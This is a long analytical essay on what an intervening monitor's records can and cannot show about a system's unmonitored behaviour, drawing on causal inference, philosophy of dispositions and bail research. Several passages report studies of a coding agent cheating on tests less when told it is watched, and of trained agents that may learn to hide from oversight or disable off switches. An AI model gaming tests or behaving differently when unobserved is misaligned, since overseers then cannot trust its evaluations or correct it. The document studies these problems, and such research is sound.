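# What an intervening monitor can show about how a system would behave without it

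## What an intervening monitor cannot observe

A monitor is a person, program or model that watches a system and judges what it does. Fraud filters at banks, alarms in hospitals and the software guardrails around AI agents are all monitors, and many also act, by stopping a payment, calling a nurse or refusing a command. Because acting changes what happens next, the monitor's records cannot show the system's unintervened behaviour, meaning what it would have done in the same situation if the monitor had not acted. Researchers in several fields have run into this problem separately, under names such as selective labels, observer effects, evaluation awareness and counterfactual replay. This report uses "blind zone", which is not an established term, for the questions about unintervened behaviour that nobody can answer from a monitor's own records.

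When a monitor stops a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on a computer to finish a programming task) from deleting a directory, and the agent goes on to do something else, the log records only the request and the refusal. It doesn't show whether the deletion would have destroyed live data. The directory might have held only temporary files, the agent might have already made a backup, or the command might have wiped a customer database.

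An intervening monitor, which blocks, replaces or questions actions, removes observations that would have settled its verdict. A passive monitor, which only records and judges, can get those observations by waiting. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking software while it runs, describes a monitor that reads an execution step by step and returns true, false or a question mark. The question mark means that the steps so far fit both executions that obey the rule and executions that break it. In one example, a system emits a string of identical harmless signals, followed at some point either by an error or by a signal that permanently rules out error. A passive monitor returns the question mark until that point and then a definite verdict. If an intervening monitor stops the run during the harmless signals as a precaution, the verdict remains a question mark.

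*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring, in which overseers detect and interpret cues, from intervention, in which they stop, override or modify what the system does. In that framework, overseers gather evidence until it warrants intervening. Once they intervene, they can no longer observe how that run would have continued without them.

*Intervention and Experiment*, by the philosopher Mikhalevich, contrasts interventions with what the literature calls mere interactions, such as staining a cell, which make parts of a system visible without changing how it works. These count as mere interactions only if they don't change the properties the researcher wants to study. A monitor that never blocks anything can still change those properties, so it isn't necessarily passive.

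### Two outcomes for every run

The usual notation for this problem comes from statistics. Let Y equal 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. Each run has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it, and the effect of the intervention on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). If the deletion would have destroyed live data and the block prevented it, then Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 and the effect is −1. If the directory held only temporary files, both outcomes are 0 and the block had no effect. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same run, so nobody can observe the effect on that run. Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

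Holland argues that even someone who flicks a light switch relies on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which is that the room would have stayed dark. They would lose confidence in that assumption if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Much laboratory science relies on the same kind of assumption. A researcher measures a piece of equipment untreated, assumes that it would still give the same reading later, then treats it and compares the new reading with the old one. Holland calls this the scientific solution. Careful work can make its assumption plausible, but the assumption can't be tested.

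His statistical solution estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so the two averages can come from different units. An engineer who switches the monitor off for a random half of 2,000 runs can compare the two halves and estimate how much harm the monitor prevents on average. The engineer still cannot tell whether any particular blocked run would have gone wrong.

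The comparison depends on how runs are assigned to the arms. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats the unseen potential outcomes as missing data. Random assignment makes them "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski thinks an ideal randomized experiment, with full compliance and follow-up, is perhaps the only setting in which scientists agree that this assumption is highly credible. Mikhalevich gives more credit to studies without intervention. Her main example is John Snow's work on cholera in nineteenth-century London, where a household's water supply was effectively random with respect to factors such as social class, so comparable groups already existed before Snow drew his maps. On her account, a controlled comparison secures the causal conclusion whether or not an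 experimenter intervened.

A monitor's log meets neither standard. The monitor blocked runs based on how dangerous they looked, so the blocked and unblocked runs are not comparable groups.

### Action, expectation and learning

A monitor changes behaviour most plainly when it intervenes. Suppose it blocks an agent's command to delete a directory. The agent reads a refusal, and every later step responds to that refusal. If the agent then tries to delete the directory in a roundabout way, the log contains a workaround that would not exist without the block. Such behaviour is induced, meaning that it occurs because the monitor acted or because the system expected it to.

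An expected intervention can change behaviour even if it never happens. Researchers who evaluate new policies call this anticipation, and they usually rule it out by assuming that a treatment at time 2 has no effect on an outcome at time 1. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) argues that this assumption, read literally, holds in any causal model where causes come before effects. It therefore doesn't address the researchers' actual concern, that people act on news of a coming treatment. One study the paper cites found signs that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The paper gives the plan its own variable, P, separate from the treatment A, and requires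 that P have no average effect on the earlier outcome. P can occur without A, as when a state applies for the expansion and someone blocks it. For a monitor, P is what the system expects and A is the block itself, and an experimenter has to vary them separately to learn the effect of each.

The effect of expectation depends on the kind of system. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of methods for following the same units over time, notes that a study's design can in principle rule out anticipation when the units receive a treatment passively. Units that make decisions can respond to a change in what they expect. A pressure valve works the same way before an inspection as on any other day, but an AI agent that reads its instructions may not.

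Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured such an anticipation effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model worked as a coding agent on 60 tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. A signing program that the agent could not access logged every tool call in every run, and only the prompt varied. Without a notice, Sonnet cheated on 22 of the 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when the sentence announced a human reviewer, and on 6 when it read "This session is recorded." No monitor blocked anything in any arm. When Ghosh later repeated the recording notice with a fresh baseline, Sonnet cheated on 6 tasks with the notice and 24 without it, so the effect looks solid, at least for this one model on small programming puzzles.

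It is less clear why the notice about review reduced cheating. An instruction not to special-case tests, which mentioned no observer, cut the cheating to 1. Ghosh therefore concedes that the experiment does not separate the effect of expecting detection from the effect of being reminded of a norm. A notice about review also gives the agent a hint of what the reviewer would object to, so some of what looks like deterrence may be ordinary instruction-following.

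A monitor that intervenes during training can also change what a system learns, and that change can persist after the monitor is removed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning, or training by reward, when a supervisor may replace the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. It proves that what the agent learns depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning, which values each action as though the agent will always take its best action next, converges on the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward converges on the policy that is best given the overrides. That policy may steer towards situations where the supervisor has less control, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch, or it may come to look harmless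 to the supervisor. Two agents trained under the same monitor can therefore behave differently once it is removed. The proofs concern idealised long-run training with classical algorithms, and they do not estimate how large the difference would be in a present-day language model.

Blocking runs also makes it harder to retrain the monitor, because past records include an outcome for every run it let through but none for the runs it stopped. If engineers count every block as correct, the next version will repeat the mistaken blocks with more apparent evidence to support them.

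### What "unmonitored" can mean

"Unmonitored" can describe three situations, and a system may behave differently in each. The monitor may be known to the system but never intervene, in which case the system still expects that it might. The monitor may never intervene and also be hidden from the system, which removes that expectation but still leaves a record of what the system does. Or there may be no monitor, which removes the record too, so somebody has to measure the outcomes another way, and that is itself a kind of monitoring. In all three situations, the system keeps what it learned from earlier training under a monitor.

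Ghosh's baseline used hidden monitoring, with full logging that the prompt did not mention. A later arm of the study kept the recording notice and added a second tool, which the prompt falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks in that arm and wrote none of the 4 cheats with the second tool. Offering a supposedly unwatched channel therefore did not bring cheating back near the 24 cheats in the baseline.

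Telling a system that nobody is watching is itself an experimental intervention. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports 100 debates among AI agents on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, with 20 debates in each of five conditions. Some agents read that human researchers were observing and evaluating them, and others that an automated auditor was. One group read that it was isolated and that its responses were not under observation, although the researchers kept and analysed those sessions like the rest. Vocabulary diversified by about 24 to 25% over the debate under the two human-monitoring prompts, by 22.2% under the automated auditor, and by 17.7% where the prompt named human researchers as an audience but denied any monitoring. The overall difference among conditions was modest (p = .031), and it concerns wording rather than conduct.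 The design matters more than the result for understanding what "unmonitored" means, because every prompt mentioned observation, if only to deny it. The experiment therefore compares different statements about monitoring and has no condition in which monitoring went unmentioned.

Even if a model is told nothing about monitoring, it may work out from the task alone that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

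### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs and blocks 40. Of the other 960, 6 cause harm. How often would harm have occurred without the blocking?

Write q for the share of the 40 blocked runs that would have caused harm. The law of total probability then gives

P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.96 × (6/960) + 0.04 × q = 0.006 + 0.04q.

The log doesn't constrain q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the harm rate without blocking lies between 0.6% and 4.6%. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. The range is 4 percentage points wide, which is exactly the share of runs with missing outcomes. More data of the same kind would not narrow it, because the same share of outcomes would be missing. A million runs with 40,000 blocks and 6,000 harms would give the same bounds.

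Only assumptions or a different kind of data can shrink the range. If the blocked outcomes are missing at random, then q = 6/960 and the harm rate is 0.625%, but this assumes that the monitor does no better than chance at choosing which runs to block. If every block was justified, the rate is 4.6%. A milder assumption, that blocked runs were on average at least as dangerous as the ones the monitor let through, is easy to accept but only raises the lower end from 0.6% to 0.625%. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..." Lowering the upper end requires data on the blocked cases themselves, for example from random release, which lets a randomly chosen share of them through.

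*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, remarks that worst-case ranges of this sort are often uninteresting in practice because they so often include an effect of zero. This range includes zero too. If none of the 40 blocked runs ended in harm, the monitor prevented between 0 and 40 harms, so the log can't rule out that the monitor was worthless. Manski replies that researchers with a wide range should face up to it, and that seems right for a monitor's log. Giving a single figure would require a guess about q, and the figure would look more useful only because readers couldn't see the guess.

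The range also has a weak point: the calculation assumes that the 960 runs in which the monitor did not act show Y(0). This is fair for estimating what would have happened under a known but silent monitor, provided that a block in one run does not affect the next. Estimating what would have happened with no monitor at all also requires assuming that the monitor's presence changed nothing in those 960 runs, which we cannot confirm from the log.

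Suppose the monitor's presence decided the outcome in at most k of those runs. The harm rate without a monitor then lies between (6 − k)/1,000, or zero if that is negative, and (46 + k)/1,000. With k = 20, the range is 0 to 6.6%. With no limit on k, it is 0 to 100%, so the log gives no information about the rate. In Ghosh's figures, cheating was 22/6 times as common without the recording notice as with it. If the same ratio held for the 6 harms, there would have been 22 of them without a monitor, and the range would be 2.2% to 6.2%. The upper end is well above the original upper bound. This only illustrates the possible error, since there is no good reason to apply a ratio from coding puzzles to another system. The rate could also fall below the original lower bound, because an agent that has learned to rely on overrides may take risks it would not take alone. In that case, some of the 6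 harms happened because the monitor was there.

### Which missing outcomes an experiment could supply

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts causal questions into three levels. The first level covers observation, such as how often the runs that the monitor left alone caused harm. The log shows that 6 in 960 did. The second covers intervention, such as how often runs would cause harm if somebody switched the blocking off. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular blocked run would have caused harm if it had not been blocked. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of logging can replace an experiment.

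*Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, a 2024 technical report by Raghavan and Bareinboim, shows that experiments can reach some counterfactual quantities, although many researchers had assumed they could reach only the first two levels. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a quantity realizable if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from its distribution. They give an algorithm that decides whether a quantity is realizable, given a known causal structure and a list of feasible actions. Their one basic constraint is that a unit can pass through a given causal mechanism at most once, so a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it.

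An experiment can reveal more if the experimenter records the decision that would naturally have been made and then lets chance set the decision that takes effect. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a drug court in which a judge assigns offenders to counselling or peer support. The judge's own choices keep 35% of them from reoffending, and the treatment that a conventional trial would recommend keeps 60% from doing so. The figure rises to 75% under a policy of recording the judge's choice first, then following it for high-risk offenders and reversing it for low-risk ones. The numbers come from a model built to make the point, but it is true that the natural decision carries information about the case that an ordinary trial discards.

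An intervening monitor can do the same, because it receives the proposed action before the action takes effect. It can record the verdict "block" and then use a coin flip to determine whether to block the action. The released runs show how often actions that the monitor would have stopped cause harm. This frequency is q, the unknown in the worked example. It is a counterfactual quantity in Pearl's sense because it concerns what happens when actions marked for blocking are released.

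No one can observe both outcomes of a single run, with and without the monitor's intervention. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive this limit, known as Holland's fundamental problem, from their constraint, showing that no experiment can sample Y(0) and Y(1) jointly, whatever the causal structure. The limit matters even to someone who cares only about totals. Suppose half of the flagged actions cause harm when released, and one flagged run in ten ends in harm even when the monitor blocks it, perhaps because the block leaves a job half finished. Blocking could then have saved 40% of flagged runs and harmed none, or saved 50% and harmed another 10%. Any trial would give the same two averages in either case.

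*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists joint quantities of this type as assumptions rather than as possible trials. One can assume on substantive grounds that the intervention never causes the harm it is meant to prevent, which would settle the example at 40%, but no trial will confirm that assumption. This does not make the quantity meaningless. According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), a counterfactual can be well defined even when no available experiment can measure it, and which counterfactuals an experiment can measure depends on the available operations.

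The rule that a unit passes through a mechanism only once seems less secure for software than for patients. Raghavan and Bareinboim hold that repeating an experiment on the same patient amounts to testing a new unit, because hidden factors may have changed. An engineer can restore a program from a saved state and run the other branch. The restored program is the same unit only if every input to the original run is also restored, including the random draws and the replies of outside services. A null control, in which the program is rerun with nothing changed, gives some measure of how fully those inputs were restored.

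## Thought experiments about devices that step in

Claims about what a thing would do if left alone are mostly claims about its dispositions, the standing tendencies that words such as "fragile", "poisonous" and "irascible" describe. A glass can be fragile for a century without anyone striking it. The philosopher C. B. Martin used an imaginary machine that reacts when an object is tested to refute the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which philosophers had long accepted. This analysis says that x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s, which implies that a proper test would always reveal the disposition.

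### The electro-fink

Martin's example circulated for decades before he published it in 1994. In it, a dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and then makes the wire live "for the duration of the contact" (Martin, quoted in Hájek, *Minkish dispositions*). Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live. But the wire is dead, because nothing has touched it and the machine has not acted. Martin then sets the machine to a "reverse cycle", in which it makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. This wire is live, although no current would flow on contact. An electrician who tested both wires with a meter would get both wrong, and would become more confident in the wrong answers by repeating the tests.

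Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone put it to the test. He considers the objection that if the disposition takes a moment to vanish, the response should happen in that moment, and if it vanishes instantly, the causation involved is so unusual that our intuitions about it carry little weight. Lewis replies that many responses take time, as when cracks spread through a glass, and that losing the disposition partway stops the process. If the response is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, the electro-fink on its reverse cycle, which makes a live wire dead when a conductor touches it, could be just a fast circuit-breaker.

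Some devices act before the test begins. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but senses when someone is about to view it and blushes bright red, so it would look red to any viewer. Lewis notes that a defender of the simple analysis can answer such cases by supposing that the stimulus arrives without whatever normally precedes it. A chameleon with no forewarning would stay green and look green. Unannounced inspections rely on the same reasoning, and they work only if the inspector can arrive without warning.

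Johnston also gives a real example, rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the rods of the eye. It is crimson until enough light reaches it, then bleaches to yellow and finally turns transparent. Good viewing conditions therefore destroy the colour a viewer wants to see. Researchers know that rhodopsin is crimson because they can view it in light too weak to bleach it. They could not use this method on a chameleon that reacted to even the faintest light.

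### Lewis's repair and the problem of antidotes

In Lewis's best-known example, a sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass, an exact duplicate of the others from its production line. He leaves the glass unchanged but watches it, resolved to cast a spell that toughens it if anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis holds that it is still fragile, because exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, and its unprotected duplicates are fragile. Striking an unprotected glass would show what the protected one would do without the sorcerer, but only because Lewis stipulates that the glasses are exact duplicates.

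To repair the analysis, Lewis brings in the causal basis of a disposition, the property that together with the stimulus causes the response. In a glass, this might be some feature of its molecular structure. On his reformed analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an "x-complete" cause of r. A cause is x-complete if it includes every intrinsic property of x that helps to cause the response, though it may leave out things in the surroundings.

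The requirement that x keep B handles the sorcerer case, because a struck glass that kept its original structure would break. The completeness requirement handles the case of a glass that has only part of what it needs to break and would gain the rest when struck. Such a glass is not yet fragile, even though the part it has would help cause it to break.

Lewis shows why we cannot shorten the repair by holding everything intrinsic to the glass fixed and asking whether it would then break. A struck glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same could not bend, vibrate or carry a shock wave, so it would not break. To learn what a thing would do without interference, we have to decide which of its properties to hold fixed and let the others respond.

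Lewis's repair works only against devices that remove the causal basis of a disposition. Johnston describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside that keeps it from deforming when knocked, so it doesn't break. The packing masks the cup's fragility without changing the glass. He also describes the reverse, mimicking, in which a sturdy gold chalice would shatter if dropped, but only because an angel has decided to shatter it.

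In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) restates his 1998 argument about poisons. Someone swallows a fatal dose after taking an antidote that changes the body's physiology. The poison keeps its causal basis throughout, but the person lives. Lewis's condition therefore fails, and his analysis wrongly implies that the substance was not disposed to kill. In *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, Gundersen (2017) considers a range of possible defences and concludes that some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's additions redundant.

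Lewis would include the absence of the antidote in the stimulus, so that a poison is a substance disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote. Bird has two objections to extending this to every antidote. First, a disposition to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison cannot explain the death of someone who takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and is then killed by a cobra bite. The victim had taken an antidote, though dimercaprol does nothing against cobra venom. Second, nobody could complete the list of antidotes.

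The difference between finks and antidotes also applies to monitors. A monitor that blocks a command works like an antidote, because it prevents the result without changing the system, while one that changes the system, as overrides during training can, works more like a fink that has already acted. Bird's second objection applies to monitors too. Most systems operate behind several safeguards, some of which nobody thinks of as safeguards, so there is no definite answer to what a system would do with nothing holding it back. Anyone asking how a system would behave without intervention therefore has to specify which monitor is absent.

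### Whether the fink can be part of the thing

The sorcerer is not part of the glass. If the glass instead had a built-in mechanism that toughened it on impact, would it still be fragile?

Lewis considers a critic who says that the glass would not be fragile, because its real disposition is a compound one. The glass has a state that resembles fragility and a disposition to lose that state when struck, and the critic thinks it misleading to mention only the first. Lewis disagrees, because his reformed analysis allows a thing to have opposite dispositions at the same time. The glass has a property B that would cause it to break if it were struck and kept B, and a property B\* that would cause it to lose B when struck. B makes the glass finkishly disposed to break, while B\* makes it disposed, without any finkishness, not to break. Lewis concedes that this kind of case is not the best one for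 convincing the critic, which is why he relies on the sorcerer.

Bird's example of an irascible man makes the idea of an internal fink less strange. The man thinks anger is a sin and keeps himself from showing it. If he takes a fast-acting drug that calms him as soon as someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, he stays irascible and blocks only the display, which is closer to an antidote. In both cases it is natural to call him an irascible man who controls himself. Lewis's critic would have us give up that sort of description.

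Whether a feature is intrinsic to a thing depends on where one draws the thing's boundary. Johnston treats the chameleon's shyness as extrinsic because he is asking about the colour of its skin. If he were asking about the whole animal, the shyness would be intrinsic. Similarly, a company that sells a language model with an output filter can describe the filter as part of the product or as a guard around the model. Whether the product is disposed to give dangerous advice may depend on which description one uses, even if everybody agrees on what the model and the filter each do.

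Hájek goes further and rejects the usual verdict even for the sorcerer's glass. He agrees that the glass is fragile, but says it is not disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it from breaking. He thinks Lewis's stimulus-and-response formula doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by "fragile". He also denies that dispositions are purely intrinsic. For example, a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He suggests including the environment in the stimulus, or ascribing the disposition to the thing and its environment together. This matters because *Improving bird's antidotes* (2003) argues that even Bird's cases succeed only if dispositions are intrinsic.

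Lewis has a good reason to resist the idea that surroundings can serve as the basis of a disposition. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who would hurt anyone who bothered him. If surroundings could serve as the basis of a disposition, Willie himself would be disposed to harm people who bother him. Lewis thinks this disposition obviously belongs to the brother. Similarly, if a monitor always blocks an agent's harmful commands, the two are safe together, but that seems to tell us little about the agent itself.

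### Frankfurt's intervener

An electro-fink acts on every test, but *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes an intervener who may never have to act. Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt begins with a man named Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his original decision. Frankfurt holds him responsible, but admits that it would be hard for anyone to know whether the threat or his earlier reasons had moved him. One objection is that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

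Frankfurt's next version avoids both difficulties. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and only if it is clear that Jones will decide against what Black wants does he ensure the decision he wants, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. In fact, Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him on that ground, since "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

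If that is true, then whenever Black stays idle, Jones does what he would have done without Black. This depends on two stipulations. One is that Jones is unaware of Black. The philosopher Fischer makes this explicit in a popular retelling, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain to control how he votes. If Jones suspected anything, anticipating an intervention might affect his choice. The other is that Black is, in Frankfurt's words, "an excellent judge of such things".

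Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones could have done otherwise after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), they argue that Jones keeps his general ability to vote differently as long as Black stays idle, and some of them treat such abilities as dispositions. On that view, Black is to Jones roughly what the sorcerer is to the glass. Their critics answer that Jones could not have used this ability with Black in place, and that responsibility was traditionally thought to require more than a general ability.

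### How Black knows when to act

Frankfurt explains in a footnote how Black could predict Jones's decision. Jones has often had the same choice between A and B. His face has always twitched when he was about to choose A and never when he was about to choose B, so Black watches for the twitch.

Kane, Widerker and Ginet turned this into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out using Fischer's voting case. Suppose the device detects some prior sign that Jones will vote as Black wishes, and therefore stays idle. If the sign determines the vote, libertarians about free will deny that Jones is responsible, because they think that nobody is responsible for a choice that prior causes determine. The example then assumes what they dispute. If the sign does not determine the vote, Jones can still vote the other way after the device has stayed idle, so he has an alternative and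 Black cannot be certain when to act.

Mele and Robb reply with a version that doesn't need the sign. Black sets up a process in Jones's brain that will cause the desired decision at a particular moment unless Jones makes it by himself then. Hunt imagines that something has blocked every neural pathway to a different decision, but nothing interferes with the pathway Jones actually follows. In both versions Jones seems to decide for himself although he could not have decided otherwise. Critics object that blocking every path but one is hard to tell apart from determining the choice, and according to the encyclopedia, the process in Mele and Robb's version needs a similar kind of blocking.

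Pereboom's example also uses a sign, but places it at a different point. Joe is deciding whether to evade taxes, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. Such a reason could occur to him at any time, though he might still evade if it did. A device in his brain will force him to evade if the reason occurs to him. The reason never occurs to him, and he evades on his own. The device would act in every case where Joe would otherwise have been honest, but it might also act in cases where he would have evaded anyway.

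Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these replies rescues Frankfurt's argument. The replies also differ in what an observer could learn about how the agent would behave without intervention. In Mele and Robb's version, Jones, whatever he is like, votes as Black wishes, so the vote gives no evidence about him. An observer would have to find out which process produced it. An observer would learn even less from Hunt's blockage, because it is always in place and there is no separate intervention to record. Pereboom's device is more informative when it stays idle, because Joe must then have evaded tax unaided. If it acts, he might or might not have been honest without it.

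A monitor that steps in only when needed has to predict how the system would behave without intervention. Frankfurt's argument requires Black to be infallible, because any chance of error gives Jones an alternative. For an ordinary monitor, known error rates are enough. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs would go wrong without intervention, and that a warning sign precedes 45 of them and 19 of the harmless runs. A monitor that intervenes whenever the sign appears will do so in 64 runs, about 30% of them unnecessarily. It will not intervene in the other 936 runs, of which 5, or about 0.5%, will go wrong. If the sign preceded only 25 of the bad runs, 2.6% of the runs without intervention would go wrong. If the sign were unrelated to the outcome, the figure would be 5%, the same as for all runs without a monitor.

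A monitor's silence matters most when nobody can see the outcome, or when the harm shows up much later. If people can see how a silent run ended, they should rely on that outcome instead.

In Frankfurt's footnote, Black learned what the twitch meant by watching Jones choose on earlier occasions, presumably without interfering. Once Black starts intervening whenever Jones twitches, he can still discover that Jones sometimes chooses A without twitching. But to learn whether Jones ever twitches and then chooses B, he would have to refrain from intervening after some twitches, chosen at random.

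Hájek points out that a glass with a 90% chance of breaking can survive a blow and still be fragile. Similarly, a single harmless release would show little about what usually follows the twitch.

### Whether unwatched behaviour is more natural

Suppose that someone behaves well whenever others are watching and badly when alone. This doesn't show that the bad behaviour is natural and the good behaviour a performance, because the disposition to behave well when watched is also the person's own. Lewis's analysis allows one thing to have opposite dispositions and does not make either of them the real one. Hájek's match, for example, lights in a kitchen but not in a vacuum, and nobody thinks that the vacuum shows how matches naturally behave.

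This objection seems right about the word "natural". Being unwatched is one environment among others, and for some systems a rare one. If we follow Hájek's proposal and write the environment into the stimulus, we can ask a better question, namely what the system would do in a stated situation with a stated monitor absent. The case of Willie's brother limits the objection, though. If a monitor produces the good conduct by blocking everything else, the disposition belongs to the monitor. The objection covers only systems whose own workings respond to being watched, as the chameleon's do.

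Even for those systems, a disposition that belongs to the system itself is not necessarily a good guide to its behavior in other environments. Someone who takes the sorcerer's glass home, out of the sorcerer's reach, needs to know what happens if it falls off a table there. The fact that it would have survived a fall in the workshop doesn't help them.

Unwatched behaviour also matters because it can reveal why someone restrains himself. Bird's irascible man does so because he believes that anger is a sin. A second man, equally irascible, might restrain himself only because he fears for his reputation. In company they behave alike, and each is disposed to keep his temper there. To tell them apart, an observer needs to learn how each behaves when he thinks that nobody will find out.

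## Bail decisions, blocked payments and hospital alarms

Judges who set bail, filters that screen card payments and alarms that warn of a patient's decline all depend on predictions of what will happen if nobody steps in. Stepping in makes it harder to tell whether the prediction was right. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date and a blocked payment can't turn out to be fraudulent, so the outcomes that would test those decisions never occur. A hospital records what happens to a patient after an alarm, but the treatment the alarm prompted may have changed the outcome.

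### Defendants whom judges keep in jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The decision depends largely on whether the defendant would return to court, and court records later show whether each released defendant did. Jailed defendants have no such outcome to record, which leaves researchers "blind to the counterfactual", in the words of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). Anyone training a model to predict missed court dates, or comparing such a model with the judges, has outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

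This is the selective labels problem, a label being the outcome that a model learns to predict. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and it still complicates the evaluation of AI systems that advise or replace human decision-makers. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions its designers hope to improve.

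The gap matters because jailed defendants, if released, would often behave differently from released defendants with the same record. Judges notice things that nobody writes down. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), which evaluates a simple rule for bail decisions, warns that estimates from recorded data may therefore understate how often a defendant would have failed to appear if released.

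Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but 30 of them have a trait that judges can see in court and the files don't record. If released, 10% of defendants without the trait would fail to appear, compared with 40% of those with it. If judges release 60 of the 70 without the trait and 10 of the 30 with it, about 10 of the 70 released defendants will fail to appear, or 14%. Of the 30 in jail, 9 would have failed to appear if released, or 30%. A model trained on the released defendants' records would give all 100 the same risk of 14%, less than half the true figure for those in jail.

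*Simple rules* addresses this with a sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes a hidden factor of this kind, picks values for how common it is, how strongly it sways judges and how much it changes outcomes, and recomputes the results. This can show how large a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but not whether a factor of that size exists.

### What lenient judges reveal

Court records can partly fill in the missing outcomes, because judges differ in strictness and often receive cases more or less at random. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that the most severe judge in their study imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient only 33.6%, although chance decided which judge each defendant faced. That study covered sentences rather than bail, but if bail judges differ in the same way, lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges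 would have jailed, and the records show what those defendants did next.

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 120 fail to appear. A stricter judge sees another 1,000 and releases 700, of whom 80 fail to appear. To compare a risk model with the stricter judge, we rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk scores and count the 200 with the highest scores as jailed. That leaves 700, as many as the stricter judge released, and the records show whether each one appeared. If 50 of them failed to appear, the model's failure rate is 50 in 1,000 cases, or 5%, compared with 8% for the stricter judge.

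Contraction avoids guessing how detained defendants would have behaved because it only removes people from the released group. It therefore cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, because there are no outcomes for the 10% whom even the most lenient judge detained. It also relies on one judge's caseload, which makes the estimates noisy. With 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

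The 5% failure rate is for a joint policy in which the lenient judge jails 100 people and the model then picks 200 more. If the model had chosen all 300, it might have jailed only 60 of the judge's 100 and released the other 40, whose behaviour on release nobody saw. The data would then determine the model's own failure rate only to within 4 percentage points. A more lenient judge would leave fewer such people.

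The comparison also requires that the two caseloads be alike, which random assignment ensures on average, and that the choice of judge affect defendants only through the decision to jail or release them. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to research that exploits differences among decision-makers, starts from the same two assumptions. Even with random assignment, the second would fail if the lenient judge also released defendants under closer supervision, because some would then return to court who would not have if another judge had released them.

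If we also assume that the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail, plus 200 more, then the lenient judge's 40 extra failures to appear must come from defendants like those 200. About 20% of the 200 would therefore have failed to appear if released. Economists call this assumption monotonicity, and it is doubtful wherever judges disagree about which defendants are dangerous, not just about how much danger to accept.

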